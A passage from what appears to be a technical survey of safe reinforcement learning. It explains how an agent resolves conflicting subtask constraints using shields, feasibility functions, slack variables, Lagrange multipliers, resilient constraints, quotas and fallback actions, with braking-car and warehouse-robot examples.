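After the third round, the state at 16 metres no longer allows coasting but still allows braking at 0.5. If the car keeps braking at that rate, it stops exactly at the wall after eight seconds. At 20 metres, both actions remain available, because the car can coast for one more second.

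The process must end because every round except the last marks at least one more state. Each remaining state has at least one remaining action, and these actions lead only to other remaining states or back to the same one, so the agent always has an acceptable action. If every state is marked, no policy can satisfy all the constraints indefinitely from any starting state.

Stopping the process early gives too large a set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes the same process as a shrinking sequence of sets, each containing the states from which the constraints can hold for a limited number of steps. If the sequence stops changing, its last set is the largest viability domain.

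Control barrier functions can make the backward search unnecessary. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that if the barriers are compatible throughout the safe region, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies all of them keeps the machine in that region. A near-optimal set based on Q-values doesn't guarantee this, so an action from that set may take the agent out of the states the designer tested.

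### Random outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, step 3 removes any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a marked state. In a noisy environment, this can remove almost every action. An alternative is to permit a small total risk, but then a list of allowed actions for each state may no longer be enough.

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, give the example of an agent that can either wait or try for a goal. Each try has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the agent where it was. Otherwise the run ends at the goal or in a hazard. Suppose 10 per cent of these endings are in the hazard and the permitted risk is 9 per cent. An agent that follows the same rule on every visit to the starting state will eventually finish if it tries at all, which carries a 10 per cent risk, so it has to wait forever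 to stay within the limit.

An agent that makes one random choice at the start can do much better. It decides with 90 per cent probability to keep trying until the run ends, and otherwise never tries. Its risk is exactly 9 per cent, and it reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time. It has to remember its first choice or make its behaviour depend on the time.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) adds allowed choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst permitted policy stays within the risk limit. The allowed choices can depend on the agent's history. The result depends on the order of additions, because an early one may leave too little of the risk limit for a later one.

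### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that blocks any action that could leave the agent unable to avoid a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before training by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It operates from the first training step, so its safety guarantee covers training as well as later use.

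The guarantee depends on a model of the environment, which may be coarse but has to include everything that can happen. If the model assumes that the car can always brake at 1, the shield may let the car pass the last point from which it can still stop on a wet road.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to reach a goal along a slippery path next to lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. A good average return is therefore weak evidence that an agent respects a constraint.

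Two shields, which filter the actions an agent may take, can conflict just as two near-optimal sets can. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) calls shields compatible if they allow at least one common action in every state, and defines their combination only in that case. Compatible shields therefore never lead to a later state with no common action.

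*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. When the agent is unsure which part it is in, it chooses from the actions that all the relevant shields allow. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses one backward computation for several agents together to find the largest region where every agent has at least one allowed action and every combination of allowed actions leads back into the region.

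Brorholt and colleagues also study a line of cars like the one in the braking example. Each car can change its speed by 2 m/s in a second or keep it constant, and has to stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. For a car with another behind it, no shield can guarantee this, because the car behind might crash into it and leave it unable to move. They solve this by computing each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. Computing separate shields in this way took seconds instead of hours.

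With such a guarantee, the car in the braking example would no longer have to limit its braking to 0.5. But this only works if another agent can take over one of the constraints. When one agent has two opposed subtasks, no other agent is available to do so.

### Learned feasibility functions

A computer can't list every state of a robot with continuous positions and speeds. A *feasibility value function* replaces the list with an estimate of how close the agent will come to failure. Let l(x) be a number that is positive in acceptable states x and negative in failures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The feasibility value V(x) is the lowest value of l that the agent will meet from state x onwards if it does everything it can to keep that minimum high. When each action u leads to one definite next state x′, it satisfies

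V(x) = min[l(x), max_u V(x′)].

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a later success can make up for a collision. Taking the minimum rules this out.

Repeated updates with this equation may not settle on an answer. Rietz and colleagues, in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, therefore use a discounted version that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

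Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min[l(x), max_u′ Q(x′, u′)].

The agent may take any action with a Q-value of zero or more. As γ approaches 1, the discounted values approach the exact ones.

With a smaller γ, the function can miss failures that are far away. Suppose l is 1 in acceptable states and −1 in failures, and the agent is k steps from a failure it cannot avoid. The equation then gives the state a value of 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, this value is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens at 69 or more steps. The label for failures must also be negative, because with a label of 0 no Q-value would fall below zero and every action would pass.

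Separately trained feasibility functions can also create leaking corners. If V₁ and V₂ are the exact values for two constraints and V is the value for satisfying both, then

V(x) ≤ min[V₁(x), V₂(x)],

because V requires one series of actions to serve both constraints. In the car's state at 12 metres, the wall value is 4, since full braking would leave 4 metres to spare. The value for the following car is positive too, since gentle braking is possible. The joint value is negative. The designer can avoid this error by training one function on the smaller of l₁(x) and l₂(x).

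An exact joint function would give the same protection as backward removal, but a learned one might not, because it may be wrong in states that are rare in its training data.

### Constraints during and after training

In February 2026, Rietz and colleagues tested learned feasibility functions on behaviour trees, which switch controllers according to conditions such as whether a robot is holding an item. Their *progress constraints* stop a controller from undoing completed steps. They are based on a theorem that the robot completes the whole task if every controller respects these constraints and finishes its own stage in a limited time. Each stage has one feasibility function covering all the conditions that must hold, so the method does not intersect separately computed safe regions.

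In the first experiment, a point had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. It could choose among 25 accelerations. On a slope next to the unsafe area, actions had no effect and the point slid into that area. A test that checked only one step ahead would allow the point to move onto the slope.

Rietz and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Standard reinforcement learning** used one agent and no behaviour tree.
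- **Unconstrained controllers** each trained on their own reward within the tree.
- **Penalised controllers** lost reward whenever they took the task back to an earlier stage.
- **Constrained controllers** could choose only actions that the feasibility function allowed.

The unconstrained controllers got stuck in a loop. The goal controller drove up into the unsafe area, where the tree switched to the safety controller, which drove back down and out. The tree then switched to the goal controller again. Neither controller failed at its own subtask. No joint action set was empty either, because the tree never searched for an action that suited both controllers.

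Standard reinforcement learning took a shortcut through the unsafe area. The penalised controllers solved the task after about a million steps and committed violations early in training. The constrained controllers needed about 100,000 steps, and the goal controller never violated its constraint during training. The constrained controllers also stayed off the slope, although it was not part of the unsafe area.

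The second experiment took place in a simulated warehouse, where a mobile robot had to pick up a box and deliver it while avoiding a moving forklift. The robot had 6,250 possible actions, each a combination of commands for its wheels, arm and suction cup. Rietz and colleagues trained controllers for moving, grasping and placing separately, then ran them together for 1,000 episodes in a layout the controllers had not seen. They also added the constraints at run time to the already trained unconstrained and penalised controllers.

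| Controllers | Success | Timeout | Failure | Episodes with the box dropped | Episodes with a forklift violation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 1,187 |
| Unconstrained, constraints added at run time | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% | 34.4% | 2,782 |
| Penalised | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.8% | 43.5% | 1,155 |
| Penalised, constraints added at run time | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.1% | 27.3% | 1,208 |
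| Constrained during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.3% | 1,006 |

Adding constraints to controllers trained without them nearly eliminated box drops, but the success rate fell from 78 to 44 per cent. Rietz and colleagues explain that a placing controller may have learned to finish by dropping the box from an unsafe height. When the constraint blocks this action, the controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time. Having an allowed action is therefore not enough if the policy never learned to complete the task with the actions that remain. PSQD's zero-shot agent failed in a similar way, staying in the hollow of an obstacle.

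When Rietz and colleagues added the constraints, the penalised controllers' results fell only from 83 to 82 per cent, which is within the sampling error. These controllers had already learned to hold on to the box in most episodes, so the constraints probably changed fewer of their actions. A designer who expects to combine policies later may therefore benefit from penalising likely conflicts during the original training. Training under the constraints themselves still worked best, beating the penalised controllers by ten points. That lead is much larger than the sampling error across episodes, but the sampling error doesn't include how much the results would vary if the controllers were trained again.

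Even the constrained controllers violated the forklift condition in 19.3 per cent of episodes. The feasibility equation assumes that an action always leads to the same next state, but the forklift moved on its own in ways the robot had to learn from data. A shield computed from a correct model could have ruled out every avoidable violation, but the robot had no such model.

The study supports retraining policies before combining them, although it combines them differently from an arbiter that compares Q-values. The tree gives one controller full control at a time, and none of the tasks has exactly opposed rewards. A joint action set could also restrict a finished policy more than these constraints did, because each added subtask can remove more of the actions the policy learned to use.

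Training under constraints took little extra data in these experiments. The first feasibility function in the warehouse needed 5 million recorded steps, compared with 100 million for training the controller. The constraints also made some training faster. The placing controller settled after about 13 million steps instead of 22 million because it no longer tried actions that released the box.

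## What to do when no common action exists

A ranking and a search for dead ends can prevent many empty joint action sets, but not all. The designer may have no reason to rank one subtask above another, a learned Q-function may be wrong, or the agent may start in a state where no policy meets every constraint. The designer then has to weaken a requirement, let the agent meet the requirements at different times, or give it a fallback action.

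### Slack variables

Take the left-right pair with tolerances of 0.5. Subtask 1 accepts speeds u ≤ −0.5 and subtask 2 accepts u ≥ 0.5, so no speed suits both. A *slack variable* is the amount by which the arbiter relaxes a requirement. (It is positive when the agent breaks the requirement, whereas the slack in the feasibility test is negative.) With slack variables v₁ and v₂ of zero or more, the requirements become

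u ≤ −0.5 + v₁

u ≥ 0.5 − v₂

and some speed always meets them. The arbiter then picks the speed with the smallest penalty w₁v₁² + w₂v₂². Between the two limits v₁ and v₂ add up to 1, so the weights only decide who bears the violation. The best split gives v₁ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂).

| Rule | Speed u | Violation of requirement 1 | Violation of requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
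| Weights of 9 to 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weights of 99 to 1 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Strict ranking, subtask 1 first | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

No finite weights give a speed of exactly −0.5, because a quadratic penalty is almost zero for a very small violation. With a linear penalty, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, the whole violation falls on the subtask with the smaller weight, even if the weights are 1.01 and 1. If the weights are equal, every speed from −0.5 to 0.5 has the same total penalty.

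Splitting the violation makes sense if a small breach of either requirement does little harm, as with comfort or battery use. It can also be the worst option. Suppose u is the steering command for a robot heading towards a pillar, and one subtask requires passing on the left and the other on the right. The compromise, u = 0, drives the robot into the pillar.

For learned Q-functions, the violation is the amount by which an action's loss exceeds the tolerance. In the feasibility test for the robot in front of the obstacle, going around exceeded the goal tolerance by 1, backing off exceeded it by 6, and going through exceeded the avoidance tolerance by 9.8. The squared penalties are 1, 36 and 96, so the robot goes around. But if the designer multiplies the goal's Q-values and tolerance by 10, the penalty for going around rises to 100, going through still has a penalty of 96, and the robot drives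 into the obstacle. Weighted slack is therefore sensitive to the scale of the Q-values, just as adding Q-values is. With a strict ranking that puts avoidance first, the robot still goes around after the rescaling.

### Hierarchical control in robotics

Engineers have applied strict rankings to robot commands for years, usually through *hierarchical least squares*. Pfeiffer and Kheddar (2024), in *Efficient Lexicographic Optimization for Prioritized Robot Control and Planning*, describe the general form, in which the controller solves one problem per priority level and minimises that level's squared slack. Each level cannot change the slack of earlier levels, whether or not that slack is zero.

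Suppose a robot controls its horizontal velocity x and vertical velocity y. The first task requires x ≤ −0.5, the second requires x ≥ 0.5, and the third has a target velocity of (1, 1).

1. The controller can meet the first task exactly, so its slack is zero.
2. The closest the second task can get is x = −0.5, with a slack of 1. Lower tasks may not increase this amount.
3. Those two results fix x, so the third task can change only y. It sets y to 1.

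The robot moves at (−0.5, 1). The third task gets the vertical speed it asked for and misses its horizontal target by 1.5.

The last step is null-space control, because the third task changes only what the higher tasks leave free. If the higher tasks fix r independent directions of an n-dimensional command, the lower tasks have n − r dimensions left. For example, if the top task fixes the position of a nine-joint arm's hand in three dimensions, six dimensions are left for the other tasks.

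Some earlier null-space controllers had trouble with inequality constraints such as joint limits. *NIPM-HLSP* (2021) notes that keeping such a constraint active all the time can worsen performance, because the limit takes up freedom even when the joint is far from it. Slack variables let a controller place an inequality at any priority level and treat it as active only when it matters.

The main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to tune weights between tasks. The drawback is that a low-priority task may go completely unmet without causing an error, so the designer should log each level's slack. The method also needs equations for the robot's motion, which it linearises around the current state, so it does not carry over directly to learned Q-functions. PSQD applies a similar ranking to subtasks through their Q-values, but its tolerances leave the lower-ranked subtasks some choice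 of actions.

### Multipliers that never settle

A designer can instead relax the requirements during training. The usual starting point is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping several others within limits. No constraint takes precedence over another. Because the constraints limit averages, a randomised policy may satisfy them even when the joint action set is empty in some state.

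Training typically gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ_i and updates it after each round:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · violation of constraint i)

The violation is negative if the agent satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The multipliers can level off when a suitable policy exists, but not when the constraints conflict. In the left-right example, the violations are u + 0.5 and 0.5 − u, which add up to 1 at every speed u, so the sum of the multipliers grows by at least η per update.

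If no other reward distinguishes left from right, the agent goes fully left whenever λ₁ is larger and fully right whenever λ₂ is larger. Going left lowers λ₁ and raises λ₂, and going right does the reverse, so the agent keeps switching direction. With η = 0.1, each multiplier is near 50 after 1,000 updates. By then, an error of 0.02 in an estimated violation changes the training objective by 1, as much as a full step's reward.

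This growth can at least signal that a state is infeasible. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. They prove that the multiplier goes to infinity in states where no policy can meet the constraint. One of their examples is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

Detecting a conflict by checking whether the Lagrange multipliers grow to infinity requires a finite threshold in practice, and no threshold cleanly separates feasible problems from infeasible ones. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) studies a decision-maker who sees each round's reward and constraints before acting. Its algorithm keeps the sum of the multipliers below 14M/ρ with high probability, where M is the number of constraints and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies them. With two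 constraints and a margin of 0.01, the bound is 2,800, so a large multiplier may come from a barely feasible problem. Multiplier growth that never slows is probably better evidence of a conflict.

Violations at large multipliers do not prove a conflict either. Suppose both multipliers are 20, and a safe action earns a reward of 1 and satisfies each constraint by 0.1. It scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Another action with the same reward breaks the first constraint by 0.15 but satisfies the second by 1, so it scores 1 − 3 + 20 = 18 and the agent prefers it. The same paper uses a similar example to show how general constraints differ from budgets, where large multipliers do stop the violations.

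Training with a separate multiplier for each state also swings between too little penalty and too much, because the multipliers lag behind the policy, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A network that predicts the multipliers spreads an excessive penalty to neighbouring states. One infeasible state could therefore make the agent overcautious in feasible states nearby, which is a good reason to remove known infeasible states from training.

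### Resilient constraints

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the training algorithm change the requirements at a price. Written with ξ_i ≥ 0 for the amount of relaxation, the problem is

maximise J₀(π) − h(ξ) subject to J_i(π) ≥ b_i − ξ_i for every constraint i.

J₀ is the main return, J_i is the return that constraint i covers, b_i is the original minimum for J_i, and h is a penalty on relaxation that the designer chooses. The algorithm relaxes each constraint until relaxing it slightly more would raise h by as much as it raises J₀. With h = α(ξ₁² + ξ₂²), where ξ_i is the amount by which constraint i is relaxed, this happens when the constraint's multiplier λ_i equals 2αξ_i, so the multipliers stay finite.

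For the left-right pair with no other reward, u = 0, each requirement is relaxed by 0.5, and each multiplier equals α. Equal quadratic penalties gave the same answer. Adding a main reward of 0.4 per unit of speed to the right changes the best speed to 0.4/(4α). This is 0.1 if α is 1. If α is 0.2, it is 0.5, and the entire violation is of subtask 1's requirement.

The penalty also leads the agent to violate constraints it could have met. If u ≤ −0.5 is the only requirement and α is 1, the agent chooses u = −0.3, because a small violation adds more reward than penalty. Under a quadratic penalty, the agent slightly violates any constraint that limits the main reward. That is fine for a guessed service target but a poor way to treat a collision limit.

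Ding and colleagues prove that their first algorithm's average performance shortfall and average violation of the relaxed constraints, not the original ones, both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. Their second algorithm also guarantees that the policy itself converges, under stronger conditions. Both algorithms need a policy and relaxation that together meet the constraints with room to spare, which is easier to find than a policy that meets the original constraints.

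In one test, Ding and colleagues required a robot to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but set minimums that no policy could meet. A version without relaxation produced a policy that neglected the third area. The resilient version, which lowered the minimums, covered all three areas and earned more of the main reward. The higher reward is expected, since lower minimums leave more time for the third area. The algorithm also found workable minimums without anyone supplying them, which is the more useful result.

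### Ranking constraints during training

An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a squared penalty, with weight γ, to the ordinary multiplier terms. The penalty helps the action settle when constraints conflict. In the left-right example with γ = 1 and the same reward of 0.4 for going right, the first round gives u = 0.2 and multipliers of 0.7 and 0.3. Their difference of 0.4 cancels the reward exactly, so u stays at 0 from the second round on, even though both multipliers keep growing by 0.5 per round.

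*Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) gives conditions under which this holds for convex problems in general. The method converges to the "closest feasible problem", which means it first minimizes the total squared violation and then uses the main objective to choose among the remaining solutions. Unlike a resilient constraint, it does not allow extra violation in exchange for more main reward.

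A follow-up, *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026), also ranks the constraints. It splits them into two groups and shrinks the less important group's penalty weight relative to the other's. In the limit, the policy satisfies the important group exactly, then minimises the violation of the other group, then copies the expert as closely as it can. With the paper's penalties of 15 for the important group and 5/k for the other in round k, and with no other objective, the left-right pair gives u = −0.25 in round 1 and −0.478 in round 15, approaching the strictly ranked answer of −0.5 rather slowly.

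The theorem requires a convex problem and an important group that is feasible on its own. If two safety limits contradict each other and both are in the important group, the violation is split between them again.

Andrews and Sathya's team tested the method on a simulated car that learns from an expert driver. A pedestrian sometimes steps onto the road, and braking hard enough to stop may exceed a limit on total acceleration. The expert itself does not always stop in time.

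| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Policy with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Policy with both constraints at the same level | 14% |
| Policy with the pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |

Having no collisions in 2,000 test drives is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15 per cent. The table shows that treating the two constraints equally reduced safety in exchange for comfort. It does not show that the acceleration limit helped in the ranked version, because there was no policy with only the pedestrian constraint for comparison. The convex theorem does not cover the policy's training, because the policy was a neural network.

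### Taking turns

Some compromises achieve less than alternating between the subtasks. In the left-right pair whose rewards are never negative, standing still earns nothing, while going left half the time and right the other half earns an average of 0.5 per step on each subtask. If the rewards are exact opposites, alternating is no better than standing still, because both average zero on each subtask.

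A fixed weighting of rewards often can't make an agent take turns between subtasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three places in a row. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each end and as much as possible in the middle, where it cannot stay for two steps running. The middle has a weight of 1. If both ends have lower weights, the agent spends half its time in the middle, and nothing makes it divide the rest fairly between the ends. If one end has the highest weight, the agent stays there forever. If all three weights are 1, every policy earns the same total reward.

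One remedy uses the multipliers as a memory of the agent's progress on each quota. Each multiplier rises while the agent is behind on that quota and falls while it is ahead, and the agent keeps updating them after training. The policy takes the multipliers as an input, so it can change its destination as soon as one becomes large enough. In one example, an ordinary method that trains the policy and multipliers together had to relearn its behaviour after each change, and it switched destinations about 8,000 short runs too late.

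Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every quota in the long run if some policy exceeds them all. In a larger test, an agent had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and it met all four quotas in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The agent still cannot meet quotas that add up to more than 100 per cent, and the guarantee does not limit the time between visits to a region.

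#### Whole episodes

If a task consists of separate runs, the designer can give each run to one trained policy. This works even when a run can serve only one subtask, as with the two goals that each end the episode. Whether it is a good bargain depends on the compromises that exist. In the paper that defines the objective conflict coefficient, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict:

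- **Linear conflict.** The best available trade-offs lie on a straight line between the two specialists' results. Mixing the two policies then achieves every one of them.
- **Concave conflict.** Some intermediate policies beat any mixture of the specialists. In Hunt and colleagues' point-mass task, for example, the shared area gives 0.75 to both subtasks, while alternating between the exclusive areas gives an average of 0.5 to each.

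A concave conflict can require many policies. In a small example, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the best policies' behaviour was from the nearest mixture of basis policies. The average gap fell from 0.186 with three basis policies to almost zero with 21. On a simulated hopping robot, the gap fell only from 0.443 with three to 0.231 with 15.

They also prove that for any fixed weighting, always using the single best policy is at least as good as mixing. If two specialists return (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the first specialist scores 0.6, while choosing between them by coin flip scores 0.5 on average. A designer who wants both subtasks to get a turn therefore has to set quotas rather than rely on weights alone. Routing each run to a suitable policy helps mainly when the weighting changes from run to run. In their synthetic test, moving two goals further apart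 raised the benefit from 0 to 36 units of cumulative regret (the reward lost compared with the best policies).

#### How often to switch

Switching between policies at every step can keep the agent from reaching any goal. Suppose one goal is ten steps to the left and another is ten steps to the right. If the agent alternates between the two greedy policies, it steps left, then right, and never gets more than one step from where it started. A rule that always moves towards the more distant goal has the same effect, because each step towards one goal makes the other more distant. Behaviour trees can get stuck in a similar loop between controllers.

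Following the goal with the higher Q-value avoids this. With γ = 0.9, after one step to the left, the left goal is worth 0.43 and the right goal 0.35, so the agent keeps going left. But if the left goal keeps giving reward after the agent arrives, the agent may never go to the right one.

The preference among subtasks has to change slowly compared with the time the agent needs to complete one. In the four-region test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated their multipliers by small amounts at every step, which probably gave the agent time to travel. A simpler approach is to commit to one subtask until it finishes or a time limit runs out.

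An agent that commits to one subtask at a time neglects the others, but switching more often means spending more of its time travelling. If two regions are 20 steps apart and the agent stays 10 steps in each, it spends only a third of its time where it is useful. Staying 180 steps raises this to 90 per cent, but then each region goes 220 steps without a visit. Delay also lowers the value of the subtask done second. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 50 steps later is worth about 40 per cent less, and some opportunities will have gone by then.

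Alternating between subtasks doesn't work for constraints that must hold at every moment. A car with a wall 12 metres ahead and another car behind it must avoid both at once. The agent should therefore interrupt the subtask it has committed to when a safety constraint requires it, then resume the same subtask unless circumstances have changed.

### Fallback actions and stopping

The last option is to set the subtasks aside temporarily and take an action chosen in advance, such as doing nothing. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* calls this the "void action", which earns no reward and uses no resources. If every constraint is a budget, such as a limit on money or battery charge, the void action always satisfies them all. This guarantee doesn't hold when constraints require opposite actions. In the left-right example, standing still violates both requirements.

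A fallback is safe only if it satisfies every essential constraint from the current state onwards, not just at the next step. A warehouse robot on a level floor can usually fall back on stopping, but an aircraft in flight can't. The car in the braking example can safely fall back on gentle, steady braking at 20 metres from the wall, but it has no safe fallback at 12 metres. A shield can keep a safe fallback available, but only if it starts blocking actions before the joint action set is empty.

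If no safe fallback is left, the agent will break a constraint, and the designer should have decided beforehand which one. Ma and colleagues' method aims for the safest possible policy in infeasible states, so the agent at least still accounts for safety there. But the size of a violation need not match the harm it causes. At 12 metres, braking just hard enough to miss the wall exceeds the other limit by only 0.17 m/s², yet the car behind then hits the braking car. The arbiter can use slack variables to avoid the worse collision only if the designer has encoded which one is worse in the weights or the ranking.

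During design and simulation, stopping with an error message is usually the best response, since a person can still change the tolerances, the ranking or the subtasks. Once the agent is in operation, stopping can cause harm. A robot that halts in a doorway may block people trying to leave, and a flight controller that exits with an error leaves the aircraft without commands. Asking for help won't work either if a collision is a few seconds away, because nobody can answer in time. In such cases the agent should carry out the agreed fallback first and report the conflict afterwards.

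The right remedy depends mostly on what a violation would cost and whether a subtask can wait:

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small violations of any requirement do little harm | Slack variables with quadratic penalties | The result depends on weights and units |
| One requirement clearly matters more | Strict ranking, in control or in training | Lower subtasks may get nothing |
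| Nobody knows the right limits, but a violation has a price | Resilient constraints | The agent may break limits it could have met |
| Each subtask can wait, and compromises achieve little | Quotas, or whole runs for each subtask | Delay, and guarantees only on average |
| An action exists that stays safe from here on | Fallback action, then a report | No progress in the meantime |
| No safe action is left | The least harmful violation, chosen in advance | Some harm is unavoidable |
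| The agent is still in simulation | Stop and report the conflict | Design time |
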